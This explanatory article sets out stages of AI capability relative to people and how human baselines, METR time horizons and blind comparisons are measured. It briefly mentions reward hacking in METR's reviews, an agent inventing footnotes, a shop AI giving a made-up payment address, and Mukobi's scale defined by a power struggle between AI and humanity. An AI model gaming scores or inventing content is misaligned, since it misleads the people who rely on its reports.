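# Stages of AI capability from matching one person at one task to outperforming groups of people

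## The five stages and how they are ordered

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do mental work, such as translating, programming, diagnosing illness or playing chess. Researchers have nearly always measured these systems against people, and the milestones they debate are comparisons of this kind. The two most common terms for these milestones are artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI usually means a system about as capable as a person across the whole range of mental work. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than people across that range, though authors differ on whether they mean individuals or whole groups.

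The term AGI is older than the systems people now apply it to. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Its meaning has since broadened, and Mukobi's *Four Phases of AGI*, an essay for policymakers, notes that writers use it for everything from advanced chatbots to incomprehensibly superhuman minds. One person can therefore believe that AGI arrived last year and another that it is decades away, even if they agree about what existing systems can do.

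Much of this confusion goes away once a claim about AI specifies how many tasks it covers and which people the system is compared with. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI" scale, criticizes one standard definition of AGI for leaving both unclear. That definition describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, without specifying which tasks or which people. The possible choices of tasks and people yield five stages.

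| Stage | Tasks covered | Human reference | What the AI achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task parity | One well-defined task | Skilled people at that task | About equal: it wins some comparisons and loses others |
| Single-task superhuman | One well-defined task | The best individual at that task | Reliably better |
| All-task parity | Virtually every cognitive task | A skilled person at each task | About equal |
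| Individually superhuman | Virtually every cognitive task | The best individual at each task | Reliably better |
| Group-superhuman | Virtually every cognitive task | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | Reliably better |

"Cognitive" excludes physical work such as cooking or plumbing. Each stage is a minimum, so a system that has gone beyond parity still counts as having reached it. "Parity" and "superhuman" are meaningful only relative to a specified human reference, the people the system is compared with. A chess program that beats everyone in a town's chess club is superhuman relative to the club but may still lose to the world champion. The two questions also allow a sixth combination, beating a large group at one task, but a system that does this is already single-task superhuman.

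### Three tasks and five systems

An example with invented numbers makes the stages easy to tell apart. It uses three tasks, each scored out of 100, and three human references: a typical expert, the best individual at each task, and a team of ten working together.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Highest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical expert | 60 | 60 | 60 | |
| Best individual at the task | 90 | 85 | 80 | |
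| Team of ten | 95 | 95 | 92 | |
| System A | 60 | 20 | 10 | Single-task parity |
| System B | 93 | 40 | 30 | Single-task superhuman |
| System C | 65 | 62 | 60 | All-task parity |
| System D | 92 | 88 | 84 | Individually superhuman |
| System E | 97 | 96 | 95 | Group-superhuman, if ten people count as a large group |

System A matches a typical expert at task 1 and performs very poorly at everything else. System B scores 93 at task 1, above the best person alive (90) but below the team of ten (95). At tasks 2 and 3, it scores 20 and 30 points lower than a typical expert.

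All-task parity requires only that a system not be weak at any task, so System C qualifies even though the best individual beats it by at least 20 points at every task. System D beats the best individual at each task but loses to the team at all three, by 3, 7 and 8 points. System E beats the team at every task, but its lead at task 2 is only one point, which on a noisy test would be poor evidence that it is reliably better. The team also has only ten people. Compared with a research field of several thousand, System E might be only individually superhuman.

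The scores of 90, 85 and 80 in the human rows may belong to three different champions, and the three 60s to three different experts, since an expert at task 1 need not be an expert at task 3. If so, a system at all-task parity would already have greater breadth than any single human. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might come after AGI, that a system at expert level and no higher across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human* that no human has top-expert ability at essentially every cognitive task, and that getting that range of ability would take combining a large collection of top experts.

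### Which stages imply which

The order of the five stages is partly a matter of logic. At any task, the best individual's score (*b*) is at least as high as a typical expert's (*p*). A well-run group's score (*g*) is at least as high as *b*, because its best member can always work alone if the others would get in the way. Genewein and colleagues ensure this by defining group performance as the best that people could achieve through one individual or a group of the ideal size. Therefore *p* ≤ *b* ≤ *g*. A group-superhuman system scores above *g* at every task, so it also scores above *b* at every task and is individually superhuman. An individually superhuman system never scores below *p*, so it has all-task parity. What holds at every task also holds at any one of them, so an individually superhuman system is also single-task superhuman, and a system with all-task parity also has single-task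 parity.

Single-task superhuman and all-task parity are the exception, because neither implies the other. System B beats a champion at one task but is far from parity at the rest. System C has parity at every task but does not beat a champion at any of them. The stages therefore form a partial order, meaning that some pairs can be ranked by implication and at least one pair cannot.

Only experience can show which of the two unranked stages comes first, and so far it has been single-task superhuman, by a wide margin. When Morris and colleagues rated the systems of September 2023, they put the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, above every human at their single tasks. They rated no general-purpose system higher than "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human". Genewein and colleagues expect the same order to hold, with the first AGI already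 superhuman at many tasks when it arrives. A system like System C, with even, unexceptional abilities, is possible in theory, but nobody seems to be building one.

### The uneven profile

Real systems are more like System B, but with thousands of tasks instead of three. A current system is superhuman at some tasks, about as good as a person at others, and weak at the rest. People usually call this uneven profile "jagged". Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces the term to a study co-authored by the management scholar Ethan Mollick. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most advanced models as expert at many challenging tasks but unable to do others that most people find simple.

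One of Toner's examples is an AI that ran a small shop for the staff of Anthropic, an AI company, in a 2025 trial. It sometimes gave customers a made-up address for online payments, so their money could not reach it. It sold metal objects without checking what they cost, and lost money on them. It also told one customer that it would be waiting by the store in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Later models are much more capable, so the trial is weak evidence of what AI cannot do now. It is better evidence that AI abilities are uneven, because the system could write competent software and converse in dozens of languages but failed at basic tasks that a teenager running a market stall can handle.

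Aguirre gives two reasons why "human-level" is misleading as a single point on a line. People differ enormously in how well they do any given kind of mental work, so there is no one human level for an AI to reach. Intelligence also has many dimensions, and even if someone fixed a human level for each, an AI would be far above it on some and well below it on others. AI will therefore probably be vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it is at least human-level at all of them, according to the glossary of AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers.

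Averaging does not make the idea work. In the example above, an AI with scores of 93, 50 and 37 would average 60, the same as the typical expert, but it would be a bad replacement for the expert at two of the three tasks. A published total has the same problem. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) rates systems on ten cognitive domains taken from a psychological theory of human abilities. It gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, 57%. The rise is informative, but many different profiles add up to 57%. The paper stresses how uneven the profiles are and warns of "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a severe weakness and so looks more broadly able than it is.

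Some researchers conclude that AGI is not a threshold. They argue that if capability profiles stay jagged, there is no single quantity to track and no agreed way to combine the many separate ones, so the question of when AGI will arrive has no definite meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports this objection and partly answers it. A definition that requires human expert level at all tasks remains coherent however jagged the profile, because it depends only on whether the weakest abilities have reached that level. Progress toward that level is harder to judge, since a system ahead of people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the last 20 percent.

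The example supports this reply, because a system with scores of 97, 96 and 60 beats the team of ten at two of the three tasks but is still only at the stage of all-task parity.

One remedy is to publish the profile itself. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, problem solving and social cognition, and giving the same tests to a large sample of adults. They would then report the share of adults the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on every faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Several of the faculties don't have good tests yet, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the link between a weak faculty and failure at real work still needs evidence.

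### The "Levels of AGI" scale

Most later scales build on the one by Morris and colleagues, which Burnell and colleagues were following up. It classifies systems by both performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task, measured in percentiles, so a system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group. Generality is how many tasks the system does that well, and it has only two values, narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) and general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills).

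| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples, 2023 | General examples, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
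| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Below the five stages, Level 0 covers tools without AI, such as a calculator. The fourth level was called "Virtuoso" in the original version, and older discussions still use that name. From Level 2 upward, the comparison group includes only adults who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. The ratings are three years old, and the general column in particular is out of date.

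The scale resolves several old disagreements about AGI by placing the competing definitions at different levels. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that chatbots were already AGI, which on this scale means Emerging AGI. Legg's definition fits Competent AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Morris and colleagues place nearer to Exceptional AGI.

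It also has gaps. A general rating requires the stated performance at "most" cognitive tasks, but the share is not specified, beyond a guess that it will be very high and probably short of 100%. All-task parity, which requires "virtually every" task, is therefore somewhat stricter than Competent AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide generality itself into levels; according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, they object that "narrow or general" is too crude a choice. The top level, ASI, compares an AI only with individuals, so it includes a system that outperforms every person but loses to a good team. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term ASI for systems that outperform large groups of experts.

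### Three other scales

Bloomberg made OpenAI's own scale public in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists its five levels: Chatbots, which converse; Reasoners, with human-level problem-solving; Agents, which take actions; Innovators, which help with invention; and Organizations, which can do the work of an organization. Quartz adds that a Reasoner should solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate working without tools, and that an Agent should be able to act on a user's behalf for several days.

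Critics object that nothing requires OpenAI's five levels to come in their numbered order. Many people act reliably on others' behalf for days at a time without a doctorate-holder's skill at solving problems, so Agents need not come after Reasoners. Many organizations run grocery stores or taxi fleets well without employing anyone with a doctorate. An AI might also invent things before anyone could trust it to work alone for a week. On this view, the five levels are different uses of AI rather than degrees of one ability. OpenAI could answer that it expects the levels to arrive in this order, which may prove correct, but the order would then be a forecast, since a system could be an Innovator without being an Agent. By contrast, any individually superhuman system must also have all-task parity. Part of the problem is that acting for several days is a matter of autonomy, which Morris and colleagues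 put on a separate scale because people may choose not to let a capable system act on its own.

Aguirre's table follows the two questions more closely. It starts with narrow AI, followed by general-purpose systems that perform at average human level ("human-competitive") and then at expert level on most tasks ("expert-competitive"). Next is "full" AGI, which autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. The last row is superintelligence, which outperforms collective human expertise.

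Mukobi divides AGI into four phases: below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent. Human-level systems can do a wide range of valuable human tasks, though not necessarily all. The moderately superhuman phase begins when people regularly see an AI do things that no human they know could have done. Mukobi defines the last boundary by an imagined struggle for power between AI and humanity rather than by tasks. Humanity would have even odds of winning against a moderately superhuman system and no chance against a superintelligent one. He considers the phases blurry because abilities advance at different rates.

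Any mapping between the scales is approximate, and general systems that fall short of all-task parity need a row of their own.

| Stage | Morris and colleagues | OpenAI | Aguirre | Mukobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task parity | Competent Narrow AI | None | Narrow AI | None |
| Single-task superhuman | Superhuman Narrow AI | None | Narrow AI | None |
| General, but short of all-task parity | Emerging AGI | Chatbots | Human-competitive | Below-human |
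| All-task parity | Competent AGI | Reasoners, for problem-solving only | Expert-competitive | Human-level |
| Individually superhuman | ASI | None | Full AGI | Moderately superhuman |
| Group-superhuman | None | Organizations, at parity only | Superintelligence | Superintelligent |
| Group used as a threshold | None | One organization | Collective human expertise | All of humanity |

Agents and Innovators are missing because either term could describe a system well below all-task parity or one far above it.

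Three of the four scales include a group threshold, but they put it in very different places. OpenAI's top level requires an AI to match the work of an organization, without specifying which one. Fortune (2024) questioned where superintelligence fit on such a scale, since OpenAI had described it as more intelligent than all humans combined. An AI that ran a chain of grocery stores without staff could reasonably be placed at OpenAI's fifth level, yet might be far below Aguirre's last row. Mukobi's threshold is of a different kind because the outcome of a struggle for power depends on resources and position as well as skill, so a system that outperformed every research institute on Earth could still lose to people who control its electricity supply.

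## How a comparison with people is made

Every stage on the scale depends on a comparison with people. Whoever runs the comparison chooses the people, how long they get, which tools they may use, and how many resources the AI may use. They also decide how often the AI must succeed and whether a good average can make up for a few terrible failures. Any one of these choices can determine whether the same system ranks below or above people.

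### Which people

On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, the human score depends on whether people are scored individually or as a panel. Test-takers solved 60% of the puzzles on average, but every puzzle was solved by at least two people, so the panel scores 100%. An AI that scores 80% is well above the average test-taker and well below the panel. The two human figures differ because people fail at different puzzles, and the panel gets credit for a puzzle even if only two of its members solve it. Designers who keep only the puzzles that somebody has solved guarantee the panel a perfect score. The best individual's score could lie anywhere between the two figures. The panel's score also doesn't measure how well a team would do working together, because it pools answers that people gave separately.

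The number of people in the comparison matters too. In 2017, CheXNet, a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists in its test. That is decent evidence that it matched a typical radiologist, but four people are far too few to represent the best radiologists.

Even "expert" can mean different things. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. They start each task without prior context, as the AI does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares the AI with a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who had worked on the same project for a year might finish much faster, so an AI that matches METR's contractors could still be a poor substitute for regular staff.

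### Tools, time and money

A language model cannot take most tests by itself. It needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that passes it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a successor test of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context (the material available to it at any moment).

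The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because every company's model gets the same harness, which makes sense for ranking models. The 99.9% score is more suitable for judging what the best available system can do, provided that its harness contains no help specific to the test. A harness that gives only general help is like a notepad, which also helps people do better and isn't considered cheating.

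The effect is often much smaller. When METR (2026) moved its tests from one harness to another, OpenAI's o3 model fell from 94 minutes to 78 on METR's main measure, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. All the differences were within the margins of error, although a closer analysis of the scores showed that o3 and one other model did do somewhat better with the old harness.

The amount spent on running a model can change the result as much as the harness does. In late 2024, o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the puzzles, while workers recruited online averaged about 64%. But o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, which cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person can solve one for about $5. It was therefore better than the average worker only if cost is ignored. In 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52 cents per puzzle.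 A system that first matches people at a very high cost may do so cheaply a year or two later, but it won't replace them until then.

Time limits also affect the comparison. In METR's original experiment, people had eight hours per task and earned extra for speed or success, while the models had no time limit and a generous limit on the amount of text they could use. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, so a short deadline for both sides would favor the AI.

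### Averages and rare failures

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines a chess program that can defeat a world champion but loses to an amateur, and asks whether it is good at chess. Opponents have found weaknesses of this kind in real Go programs. An average over many games would hide such a weakness if few opponents knew how to exploit it.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines two ways to score a system. The first is its average performance, which is its expected score on a task drawn at random from a stated mix of tasks. The second, stricter measure is the highest score that the system reaches with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the share of bad failures that the user will tolerate. Suppose an AI scores 95 on 98% of tasks and 0 on the other 2%, and a human expert scores 90 on every task. The AI's average is 93.1, so it beats the expert on the first measure.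 On the stricter measure, the AI still beats the expert if δ is 5%, because its score is 95, but it loses if δ is 1%, because its score drops to 0.

A δ of 5% is acceptable for an AI that drafts advertisements, because someone will throw the bad ones away, but not for one that sets drug doses. The stricter standard is much harder to test, since a test of 50 tasks will often contain no example of a failure that happens once in 100. Burden adds that the number of test cases needed for the same coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. Three features with ten settings each give 1,000 combinations, and six such features give a million.

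To fix this, he proposes measuring what a system can handle instead of its percentage score. A score of 80% on a set of mazes means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the mazes were. The largest maze a system can reliably solve is more informative, because it doesn't change when the tester adds easy mazes.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure works in roughly this way, with the time that people need for a task in place of the size of the maze. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The procedure has four steps:

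1. METR pays people to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, it is a two-hour task.
2. The AI attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for reward hacking, in which an AI gets the points without doing the work, and correct the scores.
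3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as *p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 1/2. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* / 4^(1/*k*). For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that is three hours if *k* is 1 and 45 minutes if *k* is 0.5. The same model's 99% horizon would be about seven minutes if *k* is 1. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short,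 and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, and the AI may finish them much sooner. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular 12-hour task may be higher or lower. GPT-5, whose horizon at the time was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

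| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the range of the tasks |
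| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About one work week | Not in press reports |

The first three rows come from METR's January 2026 table. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. The last row uses a new set of tasks from November and comes from press coverage. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes it to The Information.

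The growth rate depends on the starting date. METR found that horizons doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. The rate also depends on the tasks. With the previous set, the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. According to Faisal, the November update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth per year.

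#### Why the readings become unreliable above 16 hours

To find where a curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. If the model completes nearly everything, the data show that the crossing point is at a long task length, but not how long. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set would take a person eight hours or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which is why the margin of error for its result runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy". METR added its warning about readings above 16 hours in May 2026, along with the result for Claude Mythos Preview.

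The human times are also least reliable for the long tasks. METR had times from people who completed the task for only five of the 31 long tasks, and it used estimates for the other 26. METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates a task's length, so a task that most people failed can look as short as one that everyone finished.

The blogger ErnestScribbler reran the analysis to see how much these problems matter (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend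 line without changing its slope. One possible exception, which he could not test, is that METR's strongest people attempted the hardest tasks. Those tasks would then look too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

There is therefore good evidence that AI horizons have been doubling every few months on tasks like these. The horizon measured for any single model is less certain, and a figure such as 12 hours is a rough guess.

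#### The November 2026 update and real work

METR published new results on November 20, 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than anything in the old set, and some with no clearly correct answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, says that models did worse on the tasks that require judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

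This supports an old complaint, which Witkin makes in *Against the METR graph*, that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers because its tasks are so unlike real work. A computer can score nearly all of them. None involves other people or agents, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. METR itself lists these differences and says its agents do worse on messier tasks.

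Figures from inside an AI company now allow an estimate of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These rates suggest a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, compared with a work week on METR's tasks. Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam takes such figures as evidence that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap is growing.

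He is right about the level, but the two numbers also use different human references. METR's contractors start with no context, so a task that takes them a week might take an OpenAI researcher who knows the codebase a day or two. Part of the gap may come from this difference rather than from the AI. The in-house figures are also rising quickly. Between March and October 2026, the success rate doubled from 23% for the shorter group and nearly tripled from 13% for the longer one.

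### Parity by blind comparison

Timing is of little use for judging a legal memo or a sales plan, but testers can compare the results directly. For OpenAI's GDPval, hundreds of experts helped build a wide range of real tasks from jobs across the US economy. The AI and a professional complete the same task, and expert graders decide which result is better, or call it a tie, without knowing whose is whose. The usual summary is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons that the AI does not lose.

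The win-or-tie rate can make an AI look a little better than it is. If an AI wins 35 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 45, its win-or-tie rate is 55%, but it loses more often than it wins. Counting each tie as half a win gives a score of 45%, where 50% would be parity. Blind grading removes graders' bias for or against machines, provided they can't recognize an AI's style.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) reported that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did even better. OpenAI has since built a second, internal version of GDPval. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists it among the tests that OpenAI used to present GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

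If AI does the work of experts as well as experts do, one might expect companies to have replaced a lot of them. Epoch AI observed in February that the economic effects were still muted. Its explanation is that tests need clean, self-contained tasks, and jobs mostly don't consist of them. One of its writers tried to hand over three pieces of his own work to the best agents of the time:

- Claude Code rebuilt a web page for exploring an economic model. The page worked, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing.
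- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from data that he supplied. After two rounds of feedback, with about 40 comments, it still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again.
- ChatGPT Atlas copied a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. It moved the main text and then made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

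The third task was the dullest and the one the agents did worst. Epoch AI notes that time horizons for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. The writer put the chances of success on the three tasks by the end of 2026 at 10%, 5% and 10%, and at 50% for all three by about early 2029. These are one person's trials, he spent less than an hour on each, and newer agents have overtaken the ones he used.

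He also expects a job to change as AI takes over parts of it. If Claude becomes better at preparing questions for a podcast, the person's contribution becomes asking good follow-ups during the recording. An AI could therefore match experts at every assignment in a fixed list without matching them at the job, which includes deciding what the next assignment should be. GDPval also counts a slightly worse memo and a disastrous one equally as losses, while an employer would care a great deal about the difference.

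### Standards for the human side

Developers usually describe how they tested the AI in more detail than how they tested the people it is compared with. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons, asks for details of both. A report that compares an AI with people should state how many people took part, how they were recruited, their working conditions and how they performed. It should also disclose any differences between the human test and the AI test. If it summarizes the two sets of results differently, for instance by comparing the AI's average with the best person's score, it should justify the choice. A report without a human comparison should explain why one was unsuitable or impractical. It should also provide another reference point, such as expert judgment or an earlier model's score, and explain why that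 is informative.

Each item rules out one source of misleading results. Volunteers from the developer's own staff may be more skilled or more bored than most people. People who earn nothing for a correct answer may give up early, and their low score then becomes the "human level" that the AI surpasses. A bonus for speed can encourage careless work.

Even METR meets this standard only in part. It describes its people, their instructions and how it calculates their times, which is more than many benchmark results include, but it lacks human times for most of its longest tasks. Collecting them would be expensive, because three attempts at each of the 31 would take skilled professionals at least 744 hours, and some attempts would fail. Witkin also objects that METR's sample is very small and comes largely from its authors' own professional circle. METR confirms that most of its contractors attended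 one of the world's top 100 universities. If they are faster than typical professionals, METR's task times are too short and its estimate of the AI's horizon is too low.

These problems will get worse as AI improves. Testing for single-task parity requires a few dozen competent people for an afternoon, whereas comparing an AI with the best individual at a month-long project requires a month of work from one of the busiest people in the field.

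### Does "human-level" mean anything?

Some researchers think that better baselines would not make human level a workable standard. Majumdar argues that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot define AGI. Like Aguirre, he thinks that people differ too much to provide a single human level, and he adds that there is no agreed list of tasks or budget for the comparison. He argues that a claim that a system is AGI is neither true nor false until it specifies the family of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, how to measure performance, and the budget of computing, memory, time and tools.

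He also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make even a well-specified claim false. How worrying this is depends on what "small" means. Replacing 0.1% of the tasks can raise the failure rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a system with a comfortable margin will still pass. But if every task changes slightly, for example through rewording, a system that has memorized particular phrasings could fail at all of them. Evaluators should therefore test a system on variations of its tasks before believing its score.

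In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object to using people as the reference because, they say, people are not general at all. In their view, evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, and we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player ever, yet ordinary computers easily beat him, so he is good at chess only by human standards. In place of AGI, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, an AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important that we do and can also fill gaps in our abilities. They would measure it mainly by how quickly it learns new tasks.

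Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

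Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument if "general" means able to do anything at all, but the five stages don't depend on that meaning. They require only a list of tasks that people do and a record of how well specified people do them. The chess example shows that such a comparison works. "This program beats Carlsen at chess, with the same clock, on a laptop" is a clear claim, and it remains true even if Carlsen plays far below the best possible chess. Majumdar's four requirements also support this kind of comparison, because a claim that meets them can be tested. "GPT-5.2 has reached human level" does not meet them. "GPT-5.2 does as well as industry professionals on GDPval's tasks, in the judgment of blind graders" comes much closer, but it still needs to specify a budget.

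Testing for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence requires the same details. To find out whether an AI has learned to exceed people at everything important, someone would have to decide which tasks are important, which people it must exceed, and how much time and computing it may use to learn.

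## One task: from matching people to beating them

Chess has the longest record of any task at which AI went from losing to people to beating them. AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used chess to illustrate a scale of ability at a single task in *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry on Arbital, a site for explaining difficult ideas. The scale has eight steps, from far below people to perfect play.

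| Step | What it means | Yudkowsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing that its operators can't | Chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, but makes some surprising moves | Chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some and loses some | Chess in 1991 on a home computer, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally able people | Chess just before 1996 |
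| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves the result | Chess around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far above people, or wins in ways that shock experts | Go in 2017 (first signs) |
| Optimal | Perfect play | Checkers in 2007 |

The human reference changes from row to row, so the dates don't form one consistent series. Programs on big computers were also well ahead of those on home computers. In 1978 the program CHESS 4.7 lost a six-game match to the Scottish champion David Levy but won one game and drew another, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025). *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* notes that several grandmasters had lost games to programs by 1989.

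The date when chess programs became superhuman is also debatable. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) points out that one match win doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. It uses 2006 instead, when the program Rybka 1.2 had an Elo rating of 2902, compared with 2851 for Kasparov at his peak, the highest any human had reached by then. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player who leads by *d* points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), with a draw worth half a win.

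Rybka's lead of 51 points over Kasparov at his peak gives an expected score of only 57%. Late in 2006, the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2, but four of the six games were draws. By 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, which gives an expected score of 98% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2882. The comparison is approximate because programs now get their ratings mostly by playing one another, but "always wins" describes the best program of 2020 much better than those of 2006.

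Chess programs are now much stronger than the best human players as well. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes a series of fast online games in which a version of the program Leela beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, by 14 to 2. Leela started every game without one of its knights.

AI doesn't go through these steps in the same order on every task. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a program that plays it perfectly is optimal but not superhuman. Yudkowsky also allows for an AI that is strongly superhuman but not efficient, because it has strange weak spots where experts can see that its move is wrong.

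### When human advice stops helping

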